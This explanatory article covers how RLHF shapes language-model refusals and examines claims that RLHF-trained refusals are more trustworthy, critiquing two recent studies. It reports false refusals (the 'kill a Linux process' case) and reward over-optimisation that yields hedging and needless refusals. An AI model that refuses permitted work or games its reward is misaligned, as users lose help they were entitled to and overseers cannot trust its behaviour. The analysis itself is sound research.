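# Training refusals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether it makes language models seem more trustworthy

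## How human feedback changes refusals, and what trust ratings measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it for many purposes, including shaping refusals, in which the model declines a request, with or without giving a reason or offering an alternative. The training usually has two phases. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, including refusals. RLHF then adjusts the model using the judgments of people who compare its responses. Some developers report that people find the models more helpful and more trustworthy after RLHF. How much weight these reports deserve depends on how RLHF can change refusals and on what the raters were able to judge.

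### Abstentions and safety refusals

Models refuse for two different reasons. An abstention is a refusal for lack of knowledge or evidence. For example, if a user asks when a town built its bridge and supplies a document about the town that never mentions the bridge, the model should say that the document doesn't answer the question. A safety refusal is one the model makes because answering could cause harm or break the developer's rules. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, the model may decline even though it has all the knowledge it needs.

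Anyone who has the document can check whether the model was right to abstain. A safety refusal can't be checked against a document, because whether it was right depends on how likely and how serious the harm is and on where the developer drew the line, and sensible developers may draw it in different places. The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. When a model guesses instead of abstaining, the user gets a hallucination, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by its source, and often cannot tell. When it complies with a dangerous request it should have refused, the user gets what they wanted, but someone else may be harmed. In both cases, user satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the model should have answered.

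Either sort of refusal can be a false refusal, where the model could and should have answered. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a well-known example from 2023. A user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, and the chatbot refuses, saying that ending a life form is unethical. Lambert warns against blaming RLHF alone for such failures, because the developer's standing instructions to the model and guidelines for the training data also shaped them.

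### From example refusals to a reward model

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce more questions about capitals. SFT raises the probability of each example response, which teaches the model to respond to a prompt instead of continuing it. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples.

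Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model what a refusal looks like and roughly which prompts call for one. It cannot mark one response as worse than another, so a curt refusal and a considerate one count equally if both are in the examples. SFT can even discourage abstention. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on facts unfamiliar to it can encourage hallucination. Plausibly, the model learns a habit of answering along with the facts.

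Human comparisons supply the missing information about which responses are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, using a procedure that later work took as its model. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, then had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since nine responses yield 36 pairs. A response can win a pair without being correct, as long as the labeller prefers it to the alternative, which may be a worse fabrication or, most relevant here, a refusal.

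A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, links rewards to preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The gap between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. The gap is zero when the odds are 50:50, 0.85 when they are 70:30, and 4.6 when they are 99:1.

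Only the differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the predicted preferences unchanged (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The rewards therefore indicate which response labellers tend to prefer and by how large a majority, but not whether a response is true or good enough. Labellers commonly disagree, and those in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

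Labellers' ratings depend partly on their instructions. While gathering training data, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeller following the instructions could therefore rate a refusal low in the first task and high in the second. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that getting models to refuse unsafe instructions reliably was an unsolved research problem.

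### Optimising against the reward

In the last step the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from the new model. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the new model often produces responses that the SFT model almost never produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

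Without such a penalty, the model would drift towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this drift in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimised a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the score from the reward model used in training was higher than the independent score, so part of the apparent improvement existed only in the training score. Lambert counts hedging, excessive apology and false refusals among the common signs of such over-optimisation in early chatbots.

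Most studies of refusals use one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used. PPO samples responses from the current model and adjusts the probability of their tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time). It makes tokens more likely where the penalised reward is higher than a second network predicted, and less likely where it is lower. It also clips the updates, so that a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction gets no further push from that batch.

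*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the model's implicit ranking of the pair is wrong.

Developers have since added more stages to training. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds that combine preference tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in some laboratories, distillation of several specialist models into one. Most implementations of RLHF still include the KL penalty, which trades off reward against distance from the reference model.

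### How far a 70% preference moves the refusal rate

The objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to work out what RLHF should do to a refusal. For each prompt the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving this equation for the reward and inserting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, so in principle PPO and DPO aim at the same target.

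Now take one unanswerable question and two possible responses, a refusal and a guess. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}{\pi^*(\text{guess})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{guess})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{guess}}}{\beta}\right)$$

The new odds of refusing are the old odds times a factor that depends on the reward gap and on $\beta$.

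Suppose the SFT model refuses 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1, and annotators prefer the guess in 70% of pairs. That preference is plausible because a fluent guess looks helpful to anyone who cannot check it. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in favour of guessing. With $\beta = 0.2$, training divides the odds of refusing by $e^{0.85/0.2}$, or about 69, so they fall from 9 to $9/69 = 0.13$ and the model refuses about 12% of the time. If annotators instead prefer the refusal in 70% of pairs, training multiplies the odds by the same factor, to about 620 to 1, and the refusal rate rises to about 99.8%. The algorithm, penalty and starting model are the same in both cases, so the annotators' preference alone determines whether refusals become more or less common.

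The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| $\beta$ | Refusal rate if 70% prefer the guess | Refusal rate if 70% prefer the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before RLHF | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 79% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | above 99.9% |

At low values of $\beta$, the optimum exaggerates the annotators' split. If 70% of them prefer one response, the response preferred by the other 30% almost disappears. At $\beta = 0.2$, even a 55% preference for the guess lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 77%.

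The refusal rate after training also depends on how often the SFT model already refuses. If it refuses only 1% of the time, a 70% preference for refusals at $\beta = 0.2$ raises the rate to 41%, well short of 99.8%. A model that never refuses will still never refuse after training, because multiplying zero odds by 69 gives zero. This is one good reason to include example refusals in SFT before asking people to compare them.

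The calculation is idealised. It assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward model reproduces the annotators' votes exactly, and it treats all refusals as one response and all guesses as another. In practice, training stops before the optimum. The reward model also generalises across prompts, so if it learns to score refusals higher on unanswerable questions, it can score them higher on answerable ones too.

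If annotators only compare one refusal with another, such as a bare "I can't answer that" with a version that explains why and suggests a better question, their votes train the reward model to score refusals relative to each other but not relative to answers. RLHF may then produce much better-worded refusals, while the decision about when to refuse depends on the reward model's extrapolation.

### Trust, reliability and reliance

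Researchers studied trust in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers long before chatbots existed, and they had to separate several ideas that people often conflate. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that remains a standard starting point, distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions such as reliance if circumstances permit. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because switching it on takes too long or because the operator is confident of doing the job by hand.

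Perceived trustworthiness is how far people say a language model deserves trust, which researchers measure with ratings. Reliability is how often the model's answers are correct and its refusals are justified. Reliance is whether people act on what the model tells them. Someone who stops looking for a date after the model says the document doesn't give one has relied on the model just as much as someone who copies a date from its answer.

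Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches a system's actual capabilities. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities, and distrust it when their trust falls short. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours and ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A higher trust rating is therefore an improvement only if the system's capabilities justify it. Lee and See also define resolution as how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If people give 4.5 out of 5 both to a model that is right 95% of the time and to one that is right 70% of the time, their trust has poor resolution, and comparing the ratings would not reveal the difference in accuracy.

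Refusals make it unusually hard for users to calibrate their trust in a model. Users may eventually discover that an answer they acted on was wrong, but they seldom learn whether a model that refused would have answered correctly, so false and justified refusals can look alike to them.

The literature uses "trustworthiness" in at least two senses. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses it for scores on benchmarks of toxicity, bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, and did not ask users for their opinions. Other papers use it for a panel's impressions. A model's benchmark scores can therefore improve while a panel's impressions of it worsen, or vice versa.

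### What ratings, comparisons and behaviour can show

In a Likert rating, a person places a response on a numbered scale. Lambert gives a typical five-point version whose top step stands for a response that is correct, clear and notably helpful. Such ratings can show whether people find a model's refusals good or poor, not only whether they find them better than another model's. If raters are asked about trust, their answers directly measure perceived trustworthiness. However, a scale like Lambert's fits refusals awkwardly. A justified abstention contains no correct answer and may not feel helpful, so it is hard to predict where a given rater will put it. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this sort of confusion by collecting a rating of overall quality from 1 to 7 and, separately, yes-or-no judgments on points such as hallucination. The hallucination judgment provides some evidence about reliability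 because it applied to tasks like summarising, where labellers could check the response against the source text.

In a paired comparison, the same person judges two models' responses to the same prompt, which avoids the problem that one rater's 4 is another's 3. The result is a win rate, the share of pairs in which people prefer one model's response. A win rate doesn't measure how good either model's responses are in absolute terms. A model can win 73% of its comparisons with answers that are mostly false if the other model's answers are less appealing. Each choice also combines judgments of correctness, tone, length and format, so nobody can tell afterwards how much of it was about trust.

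Behaviour is the only direct evidence of reliance. An experimenter can record whether people adopt an answer, look it up elsewhere or change their own earlier answer to match. Lambert mentions cruder signals from everyday users, such as regenerating a response, closing the tab or sending an angry message. To tell justified reliance from overreliance, the experimenter must know which responses were right. Behaviour also has causes other than trust. A user who rephrases a request after a refusal may doubt the model's judgment, or may accept it and still want the answer.

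All three measures are affected by features unrelated to reliability. Lambert notes that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too quickly. A refusal could plausibly be rated higher for being polite and seeming candid, whether or not it was justified.

### The comparison that isolates RLHF

To find out what RLHF adds, researchers need to compare the same model before and after the second phase, with raters who do not know which version wrote which response. Many studies make a different comparison. *Contextual Candor* (Robinson and Rivera, 2025), for instance, had raters judge its finished model against one fine-tuned on different data, so the ratings combine the effect of RLHF with the effects of every other difference between the models.

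Comparing an RLHF model with the raw pretrained model is misleading, because it attributes the effects of SFT to RLHF. Li and colleagues measured four small models, of up to 7 billion parameters, before SFT, after SFT and again after PPO or DPO. Accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark fell by 25% on average over the whole process, but SFT caused most of the fall. The models' tendency to leak private information rose by 12%, mainly because of PPO and DPO.

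InstructGPT comes closer to the right design, though it concerned responses in general rather than refusals. Ouyang and colleagues compared the RLHF version of their largest model with the SFT version, and labellers preferred the RLHF version in about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports hallucination rates on customers' prompts of 41% for GPT-3, 8% after SFT and 17% for InstructGPT. Labellers therefore preferred the RLHF version even though they found it making things up roughly twice as often as the SFT version. However, the score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, improved from 0.21 after SFT to 0.41. The 73% win rate alone would not have revealed either change.

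A study of refusals could go further at modest cost by giving both versions the same prompts under the same settings and showing the responses in random order to people who had no part in training the reward model. The prompts would include answerable and unanswerable questions, and harmless and harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would look careful if tested only on unanswerable questions. The researchers would score abstentions and safety refusals separately, and check every answer and refusal against a key as well as asking for ratings. Raters may still be able to tell the versions apart with the labels hidden, because RLHF changes style and an experienced rater can often recognise it. In one extra condition, an editor could put both versions' refusals into the same words. Any difference in ratings that remained would come from when the model refuses, and the rest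 from how it phrases the refusal.

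## A 2025 study that reports more trusted refusals after RLHF

*Contextual Candor*, a June 2025 preprint by Robinson and Rivera, makes the most direct claim that RLHF makes refusals more trustworthy. Their method, Reinforced Unanswerability Learning (RUL), trains a language model to notice when a supplied text does not contain the answer to a question and to decline helpfully. They report "a marked improvement in perceived helpfulness and trustworthiness" and credit the RLHF phase with refusals that "drastically improve user trust". The study covers only this kind of refusal and includes no harmful requests.

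### How the method works

RUL receives a question and a context, which may be one document or several paragraphs that a search engine retrieved. It must either answer from the context or refuse. For a question like the one about the town's bridge, a good refusal in Robinson and Rivera's sense states that the text contains nothing about the bridge. It may also suggest how to rephrase the question or what to add to the context.

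RUL adds a small classifier, the answerability head, to the model to judge whether the context contains an answer. For each sentence, the head takes the model's internal representation of the question and the text and outputs a score $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the question is answerable. RUL then combines the sentence scores into a score for each paragraph, and the paragraph scores into one score for the ranking, which is the whole set of retrieved paragraphs.

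A plain average can work badly here because one relevant sentence may be decisive. If that sentence scores 0.95 and nine others score 0.05, the average is only 0.14. RUL instead uses a weighted average, $\hat{y}_P = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{y}_k$, where the weights $\alpha_k$ are learned and sum to one. If the relevant sentence gets a weight of 0.8, the paragraph's score rises to 0.77. The weighting is cruder for rankings because a paragraph's weight depends only on its own score. The method can learn to favour high-scoring paragraphs, but it cannot use their content again.

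Supervised fine-tuning trains the head and the text generation together, on a dataset called Enhanced-CAsT-Answerability (ECA), which extends a benchmark for conversational search named TREC CAsT. The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \lambda_{\text{cls}} L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{gen}} L_{\text{gen}}$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is $-\log \hat{y}$ for an answerable question and $-\log(1-\hat{y})$ for an unanswerable one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. The generative loss $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the usual SFT loss on the example response, and the two coefficients $\lambda$ set the relative weight of the two losses. For unanswerable questions, the example response is a refusal that explains why the text doesn't answer the question and suggests a follow-up. The model is therefore trained on many explained refusals before any RLHF.

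Robinson and Rivera do not explain clearly how the head's predicted label controls the text. They write that the system selects an answer or a refusal according to the label, but nothing in the generative loss enforces this. A model trained this way could in principle label a question unanswerable and then answer it.

The RLHF phase follows the standard procedure, except that Robinson and Rivera deliberately biased the reward model. On unanswerable questions, the reward model favours refusals that are clear, give a concise reason and, ideally, suggest a next step. They do not explain how they introduced the bias. If they instructed annotators to prefer such refusals, the rewards still reflect people's choices, though guided ones. If they added a bonus by rule, part of the reward reflects the designers' opinion of a good refusal.

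### The reported results

Robinson and Rivera compare RUL with a classifier built on BERT (a small language model from 2018), a large language model given only a prompt, and the same large model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes unanswerable questions. Annotators who did not know which model had written each response rated a random subset of responses from RUL and the SQuAD-tuned baseline on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the results alongside those for RUL before RLHF, where they exist.

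| Measure | Baseline tuned on SQuAD 2.0 | RUL, SFT only | Full RUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on unanswerable questions | 0.685 | not reported | 0.920 |
| F1 on answerable questions | 0.721 | not reported | 0.785 |
| Accuracy in detecting answerability (rankings) | 0.712 | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Rated helpfulness and appropriateness of refusals | 2.5 | not reported | 4.6 |
| Rated factual correctness | 3.8 | not reported | 4.3 |
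| Rated fluency and coherence | 4.2 | not reported | 4.5 |
| Length of refusals, in tokens | 12.1 | not reported | 25.7 |
| Informativeness of refusals, from 0 to 2 | 0.9 | not reported | 1.8 |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. The informativeness score gives a refusal one point for including a reason and one for including a suggestion. RUL's answers to answerable questions also improved, so its gains do not come from refusing everything.

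Robinson and Rivera describe the refusal rate in one passage as the rate for genuinely unanswerable questions, and in another as the rate for questions "correctly identified as unanswerable". On the second reading, RUL still answered 8% of the questions it had recognised as unanswerable. It recognised 85% to 93% of unanswerable questions, depending on the type, so it would have refused only about 78% to 86% of all unanswerable questions.

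Those three types are questions whose answer is missing from the context, questions that the context contradicts, and questions that are ambiguous or out of scope. RUL detected 93%, 88% and 85% of them respectively, compared with 75%, 60% and 68% for the baseline. The gain was 28 percentage points on contradicted questions, 18 on missing information and 17 on ambiguous questions. Robinson and Rivera say the gains were largest on contradicted and ambiguous questions, although the ambiguous gain was slightly the smallest, and suggest that RLHF taught the model to notice subtle cues. They give no SFT-only figures by type, which would show what RLHF contributed.

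### Where the higher ratings could have come from

The gap between 4.6 and 2.5 is the study's most striking result. However, the panel did not rate RUL's SFT-only version, and the baseline it did rate was trained on data that differed from RUL's in a way directly relevant to the ratings.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of questions about short paragraphs. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look answerable. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the treaty. On these questions, a system earns full marks for abstaining and none for any other response. The dataset includes no wording or reasons for abstaining, so a model can't learn from it how to explain a refusal. RUL learned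 to explain refusals from its SFT examples. Without RLHF, it might have scored 4.5 for helpfulness or only 3, and the study's results don't show which.

SQuAD 2.0 may also prepare models poorly for conversational search, where the answer often spans several sentences or passages. In *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, Łajewska and Balog (2024) added SQuAD 2.0 questions to the training data of a BERT classifier. Accuracy on single sentences rose from 0.752 to 0.779, but the best accuracy on rankings fell from 0.891 to 0.848. RUL, by contrast, used the same dataset for training and testing.

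Part of the rating gap may reflect how often the models refused rather than how well. If the reported figure is accurate, the baseline refused only 68.5% of unanswerable questions, and it presumably made up answers to the rest. If the panel also rated such answers and gave each a 1, the baseline's refusals would have averaged 3.2 and RUL's 4.9, a gap of 1.7 instead of 2.1. Robinson and Rivera define appropriateness as a score for refusals, but they describe the rated sample only as random responses, so it is unclear whether this adjustment applies.

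Robinson and Rivera did test RLHF separately in an ablation, but they measured a different outcome, accuracy in detecting answerability. It fell from 0.910 to 0.890 without the RLHF phase, and to 0.875 when a plain average replaced the attention weights. They conclude that RLHF is "indispensable" for generating helpful refusals, but detection accuracy doesn't measure how helpfully a refusal is worded.

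The two-point gain is hard to interpret even as a result about detection. The RLHF reward scores generated text, while the answerability head outputs a separate number. If the accuracy was measured from the head, RLHF can have changed it only indirectly, by altering the representations the head takes as input. If it was measured from the text, RLHF changed how often the model refused, which is closer to the question at issue. The gain could also be due to chance. If the two versions made their errors independently, a difference between 0.89 and 0.91 would need about 1,700 test questions to be significant at the usual 5% level. It would need fewer if they mostly erred on the same questions, but Robinson and Rivera give neither the number of questions nor the overlap.

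### Rating a model on the features it was rewarded for

The panel's criteria overlapped with the reward model's, which would be a problem even if the panel had rated the SFT-only version. The reward model favoured refusals that were clear, gave a reason and suggested a next step. The panel was told to judge whether each refusal was clear and polite and gave useful information, with a reason and a suggestion for rephrasing as the examples. The informativeness score counts only reasons and suggestions, so RUL's average of 1.8 means that at least 80% of its refusals contained both.

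A high score on such a scale confirms that the training worked, which is worth knowing because optimisation often fails or produces something its designers did not want. But it does not show whether the designers chose the right features. The ratings would also have risen if they had rewarded refusals that end with a proverb and then asked raters to look for proverbs.

The chosen features are sensible, but a refusal that scores higher on them can still help the user less. One of Robinson and Rivera's sample suggestions is that the user might provide more details, which is good advice when the question is vague. But when the document lacks the date of the bridge, more detail about the bridge will not produce it, and the user wastes a turn. Saying plainly that the document gives no date would serve the user better, yet it earns one point for informativeness instead of two.

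A stated reason can also be false. The model might overlook a date that the document gives, then politely explain that the text doesn't contain it and suggest another source. This false refusal has every feature that the reward model scores highly, and it is probably more persuasive than a bare "I don't know". The panel applied the helpfulness criterion only to unanswerable questions, so such refusals could not have lowered the score.

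Developers can reasonably defend this kind of evaluation as acceptance testing, since they trained the model to explain its refusals and then checked that it did. Using new raters, as Robinson and Rivera seem to have done, also guards against a model that has only learned the tastes of the people who supplied its training comparisons. But new raters help little if their instructions list the same features that were rewarded in training. A more independent test would use raters' overall judgments, made without a list of features to look for, or measure something that wasn't rewarded, such as whether the model answers the user's next question correctly.

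The panel's three criteria were factual correctness, helpfulness and appropriateness, and fluency and coherence. None of them was trust, but Robinson and Rivera's conclusion lists trustworthiness among the qualities on which RUL received higher ratings. A rater may well find a refusal polite and useful while doubting that the model searched the document properly. Factual correctness is closer to reliability, but it covers answers to answerable questions, and a half-point difference on a five-point scale doesn't show how many of those answers were wrong.

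Hämäläinen and Alnajjar described a more general form of this fault in 2021 and called it the Great Misalignment Problem. According to the summary in *From NLG Evaluation to Modern Student Assessment in the Era of ChatGPT* (2025), researchers working on text generation often define one problem, build a method for a somewhat different one, and have people evaluate something different again. RUL's human evaluation fits its method almost too closely, but it does not measure trustworthiness, the problem named in the RUL paper's title.

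### What the missing details leave open

Robinson and Rivera do not report how many people rated the responses, how many responses they rated, how much the raters agreed or whether the differences are statistically significant. Some of these omissions are common. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences that used human evaluation of longer texts. Only 46% of the papers reported agreement between annotators, and only 9% reported any statistical metrics. More of them gave the number of annotators (77%) and the sample size (85%). Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers with the help of a language model. They found that authors often leave out details readers need to judge validity, such as the annotators' training and how disagreements were handled, particularly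 when people are evaluating a model's output.

The study does not report its sample size, but even a small sample could rule out chance as the explanation of the headline result, a 2.1-point gap. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of about one point, which is an assumption, ten independent ratings per model would be enough. The half-point gap in factual correctness would need about 30 per model, and the 0.3-point gap in fluency about 85. Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 samples and three annotators among the papers that reported these numbers, so a typical study would have enough ratings for all three gaps.

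The number of raters matters separately from the number of ratings. A hundred ratings from two colleagues who both like long explanations would show only what those two think. Without knowing who the raters were, we can't tell whether ordinary users would agree. Knowing how much the raters agreed with each other would also help in interpreting the averages. A mean of 4.6 allows little disagreement, because most ratings must have been 4 or 5. The baseline's 2.5 could mean that all the raters found its refusals mediocre, or that half gave them 4 and the other half 1.

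Robinson and Rivera never state which model RUL started from, so part of its lead could come from a stronger base model. They name Llama-2-70B Chat and Mistral-7B Instruct only as examples of the large language model in their baselines, and Llama has about ten times as many parameters as Mistral. They also name PPO and DPO as possible algorithms without stating which one they used, and give no value for $\beta$. Without these details, another team could not repeat the RLHF phase.

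The meaning of an accuracy of 0.910 depends on class balance, the proportion of answerable questions in the test set. In the ranking test set of Łajewska and Balog, 4,035 cases are answerable and 504 are not, so a program that always outputs "answerable" would score 0.889. RUL clearly didn't do this, since it often refused unanswerable questions. But if its test set were similarly unbalanced, accuracies of 0.890 and 0.910 would mostly reflect performance on answerable questions and would show little about abstention.

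The most important omission is the rate of false refusals, because a model can raise its refusal rate by refusing more questions of every kind, including answerable ones. The published figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that half the test questions are answerable and the three types cover all the others. RUL's detection accuracy on unanswerable questions then lies between 85% and 93%, so an overall accuracy of 91% requires between 89% and 97% on answerable ones. RUL would therefore mistake 3% to 11% of answerable questions for unanswerable ones. The same calculation gives 18% to 33% for the SQuAD-tuned baseline, so on these figures RUL was more accurate than the baseline and wrongly flagged fewer answerable questions. The estimate covers only detection by the finished model, so it cannot show whether RLHF made false refusals more or less common.

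Taken at face value, the study supports a claim about the complete method. On the study's own dataset, RUL declined more unanswerable questions than a model tuned on SQuAD 2.0, gave better answers to the answerable ones, and produced refusals that blind raters found much more helpful by the designers' standard. The only benefit the study reports separately for RLHF is a two-point gain in detection accuracy. It remains unknown whether the raters trusted the model more and, if they did, whether RLHF contributed.

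### Earlier figures and later work

RUL builds on the work of Łajewska and Balog, who tried to detect unanswerable questions before generating any text. They collected ten passages for each question, five relevant and five random, and trained a BERT classifier to predict whether a sentence contained part of the answer. Their best method took the highest sentence score in each passage and averaged it over three passages. Its accuracy was 0.891, compared with 0.669 for GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's current models, when asked directly about the three passages together. The test set's 4,539 rankings are different combinations of passages for only 38 questions, so it is smaller than it appears. They released the data and code.

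Six of their results reappear, to the last digit, as baselines in Robinson and Rivera's paper, though three of them stand for a different level of analysis:

| Accuracy | In Łajewska and Balog | In Robinson and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| 0.752 | BERT, sentences | BERT, sentences |
| 0.891 | BERT, rankings (highest score, then average) | BERT, paragraphs |
| 0.829 | BERT, rankings (average, then average) | BERT, rankings |
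| 0.787 | GPT-3.5, passages | Prompted language model, sentences |
| 0.839 | GPT-3.5, rankings (from its passage verdicts) | Prompted language model, paragraphs |
| 0.669 | GPT-3.5, rankings (asked directly) | Prompted language model, rankings |

Robinson and Rivera cite the earlier paper but do not mention that the figures match, and they present theirs as results on ECA. If the numbers do come from the earlier experiments, RUL and these baselines were evaluated on different tests, and the comparison is unsound. The strongest BERT result for rankings would also be 0.891 instead of 0.829. RUL's lead over it would shrink from 8.1 points to 1.9, and RUL without RLHF would be no better than the simple classifier. The panel rated neither of these baselines, so the human ratings do not depend on them directly. But the baseline the panel did rate supposedly uses the same underlying model as the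 prompted one, which makes it even less clear what the rated baseline was.

Robinson and Rivera provide no link to ECA, their code or their ratings, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The closest thing to a replication is SALU, a method that appeared a month later. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs*. They trained a model on questions in Chinese to either answer or give one fixed abstention phrase. During RLHF, the reward model penalised made-up answers to unanswerable questions, more heavily when the model was confident.

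Their ablation does compare SALU before and after RLHF on an outcome that matters to users, which is how often it makes up answers to unanswerable questions. The rate was 8.9% after SFT and 1.3% after RLHF. The training also rewarded avoiding these answers, but that overlap is less troubling than it would be for a politeness or explanation score, because an unsupported answer is a mistake whatever the training rewards. Lin and colleagues admit that SALU sometimes abstains when it could have answered, but they don't report how often, so greater caution may explain some of the improvement.

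Their other figures are a reason for caution, though. They report that a model tuned only to answer questions recognised 71% of the unanswerable ones but made up answers to 88.7% of them. Both figures can be correct only if they are based on different questions or definitions. The three BERT accuracies of 0.752, 0.891 and 0.829 also appear here, this time as results on a Chinese dataset.

SALU's human ratings have the same design problem as RUL's, because the panel compared the finished system with other baselines but never with its own SFT version. Raters gave SALU 4.8 out of 5 for appropriate abstention, although its stock phrase gives no reason specific to the question. This score cannot be compared directly with RUL's 4.6 because the panel and rubric were different, but it suggests that raters can be highly satisfied with a refusal that lacks the features RUL was built to supply.

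Neither method has been tested outside its own dataset, and such tests can be much harder. *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, generates new cases in which the supplied context is flawed and the model should decline to answer. When the context included several documents, even leading models made the right decision less than half the time, and they were sometimes overconfident and sometimes too cautious. Muhamed and colleagues also found that models exploit quirks of fixed benchmarks and memorise their questions. RUL's 92% refusal rate was measured on test questions from the same dataset as its training examples, where such quirks can help a model most.

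## Safety refusals learned from annotators' choices: Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2

Safety refusals have no answer key, unlike the abstentions that RUL and SALU learned, so a model trained on human feedback learns them from what annotators consider harmful and how they think a model should respond to it. Unusually detailed accounts of this process exist for two early chat models, an assistant that Anthropic built in 2022 and Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, because their developers described the annotators' tasks as well as the results. Anthropic replaced human judgments of harm with a language model's at the end of 2022, and Meta replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 in 2024.

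### Two tasks that pulled in opposite directions

Bai and colleagues hired online crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, the worker picked one of two responses. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful responses, such as help with a crime or toxic language, and picked the more *harmful* one. For training, the researchers then treated the other response as the better one. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

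Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It also skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses. The assistant started from a model that behaved roughly as if its prompt contained sample dialogues with a well-behaved assistant, so much of what it learned about refusing came from the workers' comparisons of responses.

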